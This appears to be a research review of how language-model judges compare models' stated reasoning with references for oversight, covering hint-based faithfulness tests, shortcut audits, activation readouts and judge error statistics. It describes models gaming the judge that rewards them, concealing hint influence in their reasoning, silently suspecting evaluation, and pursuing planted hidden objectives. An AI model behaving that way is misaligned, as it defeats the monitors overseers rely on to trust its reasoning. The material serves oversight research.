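More elaborate scores had the same problem. One counts the distinct equations in a set of solutions, and another uses a language model to summarise each solution into steps and compares the embeddings of the steps. The researchers computed each score for two sets of four solutions and checked whether the set with more approaches was rated as more varied. All the scores did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse with two against three or three against four. In comparisons of single pairs of solutions, the step-based score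 did no better than counting bigrams.

#### How well the model judge did

GPT-5.2 was the judge and sorted the correct solutions to a problem into groups by approach. In early trials with simple instructions, it made too many groups because it treated a change of notation or an extra checking step as a new approach. The final instructions list such differences as irrelevant and include a rule to merge groups when in doubt. The judges in the two previous studies erred towards answering "same", so model judges seem to have no fixed bias, and the instructions matter a great deal.

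For the 16 pairs on which the annotators disagreed, the researchers chose the final label. GPT-5.2 matched the resulting reference labels on 85% of all 80 pairs. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed. Those figures imply that it differed on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% of the labels, but with its errors elsewhere:

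| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label, annotators agreed (64 pairs) | 62 | 57 |
| Matched the label, annotators disagreed (16 pairs) | 6 | 11 |
| Matched the label, all 80 pairs | 68 | 68 |

The 85% and 80% figures don't show that the judges outperformed people, because the 85% is how often a judge agreed with the final label and the 80% is how often two annotators agreed with each other. Measured against the final label, the annotators averaged 90%, since both were right on the 64 pairs they agreed on and one of the two was right on each of the others. This comparison favours the annotators slightly, because the final labels came from their own. Still, GPT-5.2 is clearly a good substitute for a person on pairs that people find easy, and far better than the similarity scores. On pairs that people disagree about, its verdict is one more opinion about how similar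 two explanations must be to count as the same reasoning.

### Training against a judge

Lee and colleagues then used these tools to study training. Developers often improve a model's maths by having it write several solutions to each problem and rewarding the correct ones. This is known to make the solutions more alike, so some developers also reward variety.

Rewarding a model for low surface similarity between its solutions mostly produced rewording. The DIVER training method gives correct solutions a larger reward if they share few phrases, or few equations, with the others. Training with this bonus maintained the variety in phrases and equations, but the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell below that of the untrained model, as it did with every training method the researchers tried. Of the increase in textual variety late in training, 80.6% came from solutions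 with the same approach becoming less alike.

The obvious remedy is to reward differences in approach directly, using a model to judge which solutions differ. The researchers tried this with a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, so rarer approaches received larger bonuses. Two variants used a different formula. The researchers held GPT-5.2 out of this training and used it as a separate judge. The table shows the average number of approaches each judge found among 16 correct solutions.

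| Reward in training | Judge used in training | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correctness plus judge's bonus, 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| The same, smoothed | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Correctness plus judge's bonus, 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n bonus, variety fell by 18% according to the judge used in training and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Some of this gap would have appeared without the bonus, because training for correctness alone lowered the two figures by 16% and 22%. Compared with that training, the bonus left variety almost unchanged (3% lower) according to the judge used in training and lowered it by 20% according to the held-out judge, so it did not increase variety by either measure.

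Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different. This is the most natural reading, but the human labels covered solutions by models that had not had this training, so the conclusion depends on trusting one judge over another. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 don't always agree about trained models either. Both counted fewer approaches after every kind of training they assessed, but the DIVER bonus for unusual equations ranked best of four methods by GPT-5.2's count and worst by Claude's. The experiment with the judge's bonus also used a single small model. However, all three versions of the bonus gave the same result, and all fell well below the range that repeated training for correctness alone had produced.

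#### Why validation does not carry over

A validation study measures a judge's error rate on a particular collection of texts. Using the judge to train a model changes that collection, because training makes the texts the judge rewards more common, including those it rewards by mistake. Suppose a model has 100 ways of writing the same solution and uses them equally often, and the judge mistakes two of them for new approaches. Its error rate on these texts is 2%. If training rewards new approaches, and each round doubles the frequency of those two ways relative to the rest, they will make up 57% of the solutions after six rounds. The same judge's error rate will then be 57%.

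This is also why a random check before training offers little protection. An error that affects 2% of texts might not appear in a sample of 80 pairs, but a model that produces millions of solutions in training will trigger it repeatedly. Nagl's list of known weaknesses of model judges likewise includes their tendency to reward whatever an optimiser learns they prefer.

Lee and colleagues rewarded difference, but a developer who wants a model's stated reasoning to match a reference would reward sameness. The model could then learn to write texts that the judge wrongly accepts as matches, perhaps by repeating the reference's key terms. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but the argument about errors applies whether the reward is for difference or sameness.

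Judges can lose accuracy even without such training, because the texts come from a different source. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a model could replace an expert in grading solutions to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test for replacing the expert on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. Its scores for whether the result was correct correlated with human scores at 0.76 for the solutions by people and 0.62 for those by models. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), judges decided whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. Strong judges sometimes used the reasoning to spot errors, but every judge became more willing to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither study tested whether judges can tell that two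 explanations express the same reasoning, so they show only that a judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the text.

Training a model against a judge doesn't always make the judge unreliable. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether solutions met the items of a rubric, and rewarded a model accordingly. Two of the researchers then labelled 664 items from 100 solutions, sampled at regular intervals throughout training. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. Rubric items may be harder to exploit than a general question about approach, because each specifies something the solution must contain. The pooled figure could also hide a decline towards the end of training, when the model had had the most time to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A developer could check for this by having people label solutions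 from the start and end of training, and comparing the judge's accuracy on the two sets.

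## Oversight tests that match stated reasoning to a reference

An overseer needs a reference to check a model's stated reasoning against. Researchers have tried causes they planted, experts' accounts, the model's own answer and, more recently, text generated from the model's internal activity.

| Test | Reference | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | A hint that changed the answer | Whether the reasoning admits the hint's influence |
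| Consistency test | The model's final answer | Whether the reasoning leads to that answer |
| Clinical comparison | A clinician's written reasoning | Whether the model gives the same reasons for a diagnosis |
| Wrong-method audit | The methods that experts accept for a problem | Whether a solution used one of them |
| Hidden-objective audit | An objective that researchers trained into a model | Whether an investigator has described it correctly |
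| Self-explanation test | Findings about how the model computes | Whether the model's account of itself agrees with them |
| Readout comparison | Text generated from internal activity | Whether the reasoning leaves out something important |

A poor result can come from a matching error or a wrong reference rather than from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose testers add "A professor thinks the answer is B" to a question, and the model's answer changes from C to B. If the model writes in its chain of thought that it deferred to the professor and the judge overlooks this, the matching has failed. If any extra sentence would have changed the answer to B, the reference is wrong, because the professor's opinion was not the cause.

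A good result can also mislead. A model might choose its answer immediately and only then write out an expert's derivation, and even a perfect judge could not detect this by comparing the two texts.

### How hint tests work

*CRoS* (2026) describes a typical hint test. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly, added a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer. A model judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then decided whether the chain of thought explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence.

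faithfulness rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

Two choices make the reference more trustworthy. Starting from correct answers makes it less likely that the wrong answer was the model's own mistake. The questions were also open-ended, so the model was unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. On a four-option question, by contrast, a model that changed its answer at random would pick the hinted option a third of the time.

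Published estimates of how often models acknowledge hints vary widely. According to *Lie to Me*, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

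Which text the judge reads also matters. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young searched the output of 12 models for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text. An overseer who sees only the explanation in the final answer would therefore find far fewer acknowledgments from most models.

### Three classifiers on the same reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young asked how far the rate depends on the judge. He used 10,276 cases in which one of the 12 models had switched to a hinted wrong answer on a multiple-choice question, and applied three automatic classifiers to all of them:

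- A list of 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns and then took a majority vote of three language models on any case without a match. It classed 82.6% as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which Young intended to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7% as faithful.

The gap between the pipeline and Claude depended on the type of hint. A sycophancy hint is someone's opinion, a consistency hint is a statement that the model gave a certain answer earlier, and a metadata hint is an answer in data attached to the question. The other two involve the grader and unethical information.

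| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Claude | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 0.28 |

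The table omits the keyword list because the list's published figures conflict. The rates for the five hint types imply an overall rate of about 82%, but those for the 12 models imply the reported 74.4%.

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pipeline and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Both classifiers ranked Seed-1.6-Flash last. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

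Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical case, a model's explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, then states that careful analysis of the chemistry also led to B. This text matches the keyword list because it mentions the professor, but Claude rejects it because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

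Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's reading seems better as a test of faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a text that presents B as the result of independent analysis is misleading even if it mentions the professor. But a mention may be enough for an overseer who only wants a warning that something might have swayed the model.

The distinction explains the sycophancy results very well. The pipeline accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. It explains the rest less well, because a stricter judge should hardly ever accept what a more lenient one rejects. Across all the hints, Claude accepted a case that the pipeline rejected in 722 of the 2,768 disagreements (26%). In one metadata case, the model wrote that D seemed "most consistent with the expected format". The phrase matched nothing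 on the keyword list, but Claude took it as an indirect reference to the hint. The pipeline may also have missed later acknowledgments because its three models saw only the first 4,000 characters of the thinking text.

Nobody labelled any of the cases by hand, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from different criteria and how much from mistakes. Young recommends reporting the range across several classifiers, which is more honest than reporting a single number, but the true rate could still lie outside that range. It would help to have people judge, for a few hundred of the cases, whether the text mentions the hint and, as a separate question, whether it says the hint influenced the answer. People agree more when the question names what to compare, and their labels would show which classifier best answers each question.

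Young's figures also show how hard it is to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% when classified by the pipeline and 74.8% when classified by Claude, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Chen and colleagues also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the classifier is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Checking judges against hand labels

Some researchers compare their judge with people, but often on samples that reveal little about how well it detects the rare label. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to detect mentions of hints. It agreed with their hand labels 80% of the time. In their main results, the judge found no mention of the hint in at least 80% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. If the hand-labelled sample had a similar mix, a program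 that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with their labels about as often.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how models handle high-stakes risk prediction, reports enough detail to show that high agreement can hide a judge's failure to find inaccurate descriptions. Its judge and the researchers agreed on "verbal acknowledgment" in 95 of 105 responses (kappa 0.53). They agreed on whether descriptions were faithful in 102 of 105 (97%), but the judge called every description faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate.

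### Whether the answer fits the reasoning

People agree much more on whether a model's answer follows from its own reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. In some tests, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture. Several models then gave the right answer after reasoning that supported a wrong one.

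Eight annotators judged 600 responses, with three annotators for each. All three agreed on 92.3% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.88. About 29% of the responses were inconsistent according to the majority, so the high kappa does not depend on a handful of cases. The researchers then compared the majority label with the verdict of a model judge, Qwen3-32B:

| | Judge: inconsistent | Judge: consistent |
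|---|---|---|
| People: inconsistent | 167 | 8 |
| People: consistent | 41 | 384 |

The judge found 95% of the inconsistent responses and wrongly flagged about 10% of the consistent ones. Overall agreement was 91.8%, with a kappa of 0.81.

This task is easier than matching two explanations, which requires deciding which reasons matter and how finely to divide them. Here the reader only needs to find the conclusion of the reasoning and compare it with the answer. Many models write something like "so the answer should be B", which makes the comparison trivial. The judge's instructions also covered cases where the model changes its mind, by counting only its last judgment. People agreed slightly less (0.82) when the researchers followed the false statement with "But I think", which invited the model to reverse itself, than with ordinary prompts (0.90).

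*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports even higher agreement on another broad question. Two of its researchers read 100 reasoning traces and judged whether the model had mainly tried to solve a maths problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Their kappa was 0.96, and a model judge reached 0.94 with each of them. These results suggest that people can follow a long trace well enough to say what the model concluded or mainly did, but not that they would agree on whether two traces rest on the same grounds.

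Consistency tests can still reveal real problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers, accuracy rose but the answers became less consistent with the reasoning. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. But a consistent response could have a hidden cause. If a model chooses B out of deference to a professor and then invents an argument for B, its stated reasoning will match its answer. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and say they did not test the model's internal process.

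### Comparing diagnoses with a clinician's reasoning

In medicine, the reference can be the reasoning a clinician wrote down for a case. For example, a clinician might diagnose appendicitis because the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, while a model makes the same diagnosis from a fever and a raised white cell count. Both sets of findings support the diagnosis, but the clinician and the model gave different reasons for it.

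The clinician may have thought the fever too routine to mention, or may have given it no weight, and the written case doesn't show which. So a low match could mean either that the model reasoned badly or that it reasoned soundly in a different way. The same problem arises with the single gold explanations for school science questions.

Asking judges about one finding at a time would not tell them what the clinician left out. To find out, researchers would need several clinicians to reason about the same case independently, or an expert to assess the model's additional reasons on their merits.

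### Right answers by the wrong method

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audits a model's method against the whole set of methods that experts would accept for a problem, rather than against a single written solution. Nobody writes out this set, so the judge has to infer it from the problem. A solution that reaches the right answer still fails the audit if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as a guess, a numerical search or a formula recalled from memory.

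For example, one problem is to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. A model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. A solution that compared all three could contain the same arithmetic for the sulfate but would give better grounds for choosing it.

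The boundary is hard to draw, even in one of Ren and colleagues' own examples. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated that the primes were close to 200,162 and tried nearby numbers until the product matched. The researchers call this a shortcut, partly because the model checked only that its candidates gave the right product. But every number has just one prime factorisation, so that check proves the answer. Calling the solution a shortcut makes sense only if the problem was meant to test some other technique.

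To check their judges, the researchers had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The final judge was a majority vote of three language models, which saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer. No model voted on its own solutions, and in those cases the other two both had to object. The published counts cover 293 of the solutions:

| | Panel: shortcut | Panel: no shortcut |
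|---|---|---|
| Expert: shortcut | 63 | 40 |
| Expert: no shortcut | 32 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, which implies a kappa of about 0.45. It caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had found: 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

Many of the misses by an earlier single-model auditor occurred because a solution looked like a derivation but left out the work. One solution stated that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The auditor accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A judge has to redo part of such a solution to evaluate it, so it may fail on problems that are too hard for it to solve.

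Agreement between models would have overstated accuracy. On a sample of 300 solutions, auditors based on Gemini and Claude had a kappa of 0.81 with each other, whereas the early auditor's kappa with the experts was 0.42. Even when that auditor and an expert both found a shortcut, they named the same type only 48% of the time (kappa 0.21).

The experts' labels are uncertain too. Each solution was labeled by a single expert, who later reviewed their own labels, so agreement between experts was not measured. Some of the panel's apparent mistakes could be errors in the expert's labels. The experts also found that about 3% of the problems had wrong official answers or conditions that nothing could satisfy. On two of these problems, the early auditor wrongly flagged a model for taking a shortcut when the model was struggling with an impossible question.

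The panel then audited 3,528 solutions by 11 models and found shortcuts in 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts in the labelled sample than it wrongly reported. That argument is weak for models that rarely take shortcuts, because the panel has few shortcuts to miss and many solutions without shortcuts that it could wrongly flag. At the error rates in the table, false reports would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut. A separate correction of the early auditor's figures supports the lower-bound claim better. It uses the share of the auditor's verdicts that experts overturned, and it raised the estimated shortcut rate in all three subjects for the three models the experts had assessed.

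Checking each step for errors doesn't reliably show whether a solution used the intended method. A numerical search, for example, can be free of errors and still skip the derivation that the problem was meant to test. One step checker passed 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts and rejected 53% of those without, often because of minor errors.

### Planted objectives and self-explanations

Researchers can create a more definite reference by training a model to pursue a hidden objective. An investigator who doesn't know the objective examines the model and describes what it seems to pursue. Someone then compares this description with the planted objective.

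Before judges see the reports, they need a rule for scoring ones that are vague or partly wrong. Suppose the researchers trained a model to recommend one bank's products to people who ask about pensions. An investigator might report that the model "gives biased financial advice", that it "favours certain companies", or that it promotes this bank in every conversation. The first two reports are true but vague. The third identifies the bank but is wrong about when the model promotes it.

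The reference can also be wrong. The model may have learned something broader or narrower than the researchers intended, and an accurate report would then be marked wrong. One remedy is for the investigator to predict what the model will do in new situations and then run the model to check. This tests the report against the model's behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

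A model's explanation of its own reasoning is harder to score, because the reference has to describe how the model works. Suppose interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, find that a model adds two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. If the model's explanation is that it added the units and carried the one, it matches the textbook method but not the finding. The judge can probably spot this difference easily. It is harder to tell whether the finding is complete, since the model might also use the textbook method somewhere the researchers did not look.

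Planted facts can also help test explanations of a model's internals. Anthropic's summary of December 2025 work on Activation Oracles describes training language models to answer questions about their own activations, the lists of numbers that represent a model's internal state. The researchers then tested the models on tasks far from their training, including finding misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. Because researchers know what they changed in such a test, they don't have to rely entirely on another interpretation of the model's internals to check the answers.

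### Text read from internal activity

If software could translate a model's activations into reliable text, overseers could compare that text with the stated reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model for this translation. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for rebuilding it accurately.

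This reward does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful or even readable. A phrase could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a person. But the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and supported the findings with independent methods. In a test where agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with these descriptions did better than agents using other methods.

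Another technique, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. An improved version (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) more reliably finds the intermediate quantities that a model uses in its reasoning. Part of the improvement comes from giving little weight to groups of activations that produce poor readouts, and from filtering out spurious words. These steps are sensible, but they are needed because raw readouts contain errors, so anyone who uses a readout as a reference has to consider what the filter might have missed or wrongly removed.

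Overseers need such references more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards monitoring models' internal activity. But the team does not consider tools that translate this activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

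Someone also has to judge what a readout means. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested two model judges on 130 readouts of a model's goals, using labels from 12 annotators. The annotators accepted 122 of the readouts as faithful.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Accepted readouts that people accepted | 119 of 122 | 121 of 122 |
| Rejected readouts that people did not accept | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
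| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The two judges have almost the same overall agreement, but GPT-5 accepted seven of the eight readouts that people did not accept. Eight cases are too few to estimate either judge's error rate well, though they are enough to show that 93.8% agreement is little reassurance.

Even an accurate readout may not show what caused the model's answer. If it shows that the model suspected it was being tested and the stated reasoning never mentions this, the model has left something out, but the suspicion may not have affected the answer. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the suspicion inside the model, or remove whatever prompted it, and see whether the answer changed.

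### Reasoning that matches but did not produce the answer

Researchers use similar interventions to test whether a model's written reasoning does any work. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for faithful reasoning:

- *sufficiency*: the reasoning determines the answer
- *completeness*: the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer
- *necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer

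A derivation copied from a textbook could be sufficient, since a reader can work out the answer from it, but unnecessary if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, so this problem may be worst on easy questions.

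*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test the role of a model's written reasoning. Researchers can cut the reasoning short or remove steps to see whether the model needs them, or they can insert an error to see whether the model follows it. The second test shows whether the text constrains what comes next. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps a model relies on with those its text presents as support. A chain of thought can do badly on that comparison even if an expert would accept every step.

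Reasoning can also produce the answer and still fail a hint test. A model might read the professor's opinion, write a biased argument for B without mentioning the professor, and then choose B because of the argument. The model needed the argument to reach B, but the argument omits the professor's influence. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses this possibility to reconcile two findings about maths problems in several languages. Tests that cut or corrupted the reasoning showed that models relied on it more outside English, yet nearly all the models' chains of thought did not mention the misleading hints. Zaman and Srivastava go further and argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable if "faithful" means that the written steps led to the answer, but not if it means that they disclose every important influence.

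Readers can't settle these questions from the text alone. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), people nevertheless read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and label whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. They are told to look for signs such as gaps, contradictions and justifications invented afterwards. But a model could follow a contradictory chain of thought exactly, or write a flawless one that had no effect on its answer. People did little better than chance at guessing which earlier sentence had changed a model's next one, so there is little reason to expect them to detect whether a whole chain of thought reflects the model's internal process.

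Such labels can then be used to test other methods. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) concludes that changes in a model's internal information during its reasoning reveal faithfulness better than the visible text does. One of its two benchmarks is *FaithCoT-Bench*. To the extent that that benchmark's labels come from people reading the text, a high score shows that the method can predict readers' impressions. Testing the method on cases where researchers had changed the reasoning and recorded the effect on the answer would show whether it can detect what the model used to reach its answer.

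## How matching errors affect an oversight decision

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 explanations, and 100 of them depart from the reference in a way that matters. A model judge catches 90% of these departures and wrongly flags 10% of the other explanations. It flags 1,080 explanations in total, but only 90 of those flags (8.3%) are correct, and it misses 10 departures. The judge classifies 90% of the explanations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

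How many flags are right depends on how common departures are as well as on the judge:

| Departures in 10,000 | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags | Flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 1,080 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 1,800 | 50% | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 1,008 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 1,089 | 9.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 189 | 48% | 10 |
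| 100 | 61% | 17% | 1,744 | 3.5% | 39 |

The last row uses the error rates of the three-model panel that looked for shortcuts in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*.

When departures are rare, most flags fall on matching explanations because there are so many more of them. Catching 99% of departures instead of 90% therefore barely changes the share of flags that are right, while wrongly flagging 1% of matching explanations instead of 10% makes nearly half of all flags right. The lower error rate also reduces the number of flags from 1,080 to 189. If an expert needs 45 minutes per flag, about as long as experts took to grade a proof, checking them takes about 142 hours instead of 810.

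### Estimating the true rate

In practice, the overseer doesn't know that there are 100 departures and sees only that the judge flagged 10.8% of the explanations. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect screening test gives a misleading picture of how common a disease is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

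The observed rate is the share of explanations that the judge flags. Sensitivity is the share of real departures that it flags, and specificity is the share of matching explanations that it leaves unflagged. In the example, the formula gives (0.108 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.01, which is the true rate of departures. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags the same share of departures as of matches. When it is 0, the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

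Sensitivity and specificity have to come from explanations that people have labelled, and small errors in them can change the estimate a lot. If the overseer believes specificity is 91% when it is 90%, the estimate rises from 1% to 2.2%. If the overseer believes it is 89%, the estimate is −0.3%, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, the specificity figure for one catalogue was based on three labelled titles, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were below zero.

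Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. When the judge has read so many explanations that chance hardly affects the observed rate, it reduces to

variance = [(1 − t)² × sp × (1 − sp) / m₀ + t² × se × (1 − se) / m₁] / J²

Here t is the corrected rate, sp and se are the judge's specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled matches and departures. With 200 labelled matches, the first term alone gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, so the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 21,000 labelled matches. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 1,500 randomly chosen explanations. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of matches is therefore a poor way to estimate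 how common a rare problem is.

The correction can do more harm when an overseer compares two models and assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

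| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result worse because the formula divides any mismatch in error rates by J, which was small. Using separate error rates removed most of this bias, but the 95% interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful.

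PPI++ starts from the rate in a hand-labelled sample of the model's own answers. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full set and its rate on the sample. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge adds little error. Here PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead. In the example with 10,000 explanations, the best fraction would be about 0.08, and using the judge would reduce the number of hand labels needed by only about 7%.

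### What each use can tolerate

If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the raw gap between them equals J times the true gap. A judge with a J of 0.8 would turn a gap of 5 percentage points into one of 4, and the better model would still rank higher. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, and the estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points. But all 24 titles still had the wrong label, and this cancellation would not have helped anyone acting on a single title.

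Overseers who flag single cases for review can tolerate wrong flags if someone has time to check them. Suppose a reviewer who is also right 90% of the time checks the 1,080 flags, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's. The reviewer confirms 81 real departures and 99 false ones, so 45% of the confirmed flags are right. The reviewer also wrongly dismisses 9 real departures that the judge had flagged. A reviewer who sees the judge's reasons first may repeat the judge's mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

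Training is less tolerant of errors, and the kind of error matters more than the rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training in which a judge that makes random errors decides which answers to reward. The modelled training moves towards correct answers when J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is above zero. It makes no progress when J is zero and moves away from correct answers when J is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested training on programming tasks and found that the best average reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%.

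Those were random errors, which a model can't learn to cause. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made a judge of arithmetic answers err in consistent ways. When it wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and training only slowed. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect judge. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, because a model can add that word and still do the sum, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

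Wrong flags are the main problem in review, but in training the main danger is missed departures. Wrong flags can also do harm in training if they fall on one kind of honest explanation. A model that loses reward whenever it describes an unusual method may learn to describe the usual one, regardless of how it reached the answer.

### One reference or several

Some of the 990 wrong flags in the example could be honest explanations that reach the conclusion by different but sound reasoning. A better judge of sameness won't remove these flags, because the explanations do differ from the reference. A model that often uses unusual methods will get more of them, which is one way error rates can differ between models.

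An obvious remedy is to write several reference solutions and score each explanation against the one it matches best. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) applies this to a set of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems. Experts looked for other solutions, with suggestions from a language model, and kept those that were correct and substantially different. They wrote a second solution for 72 problems and a third for 14. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second solution, but this is only weak evidence that the other 29 can be solved in just one way.

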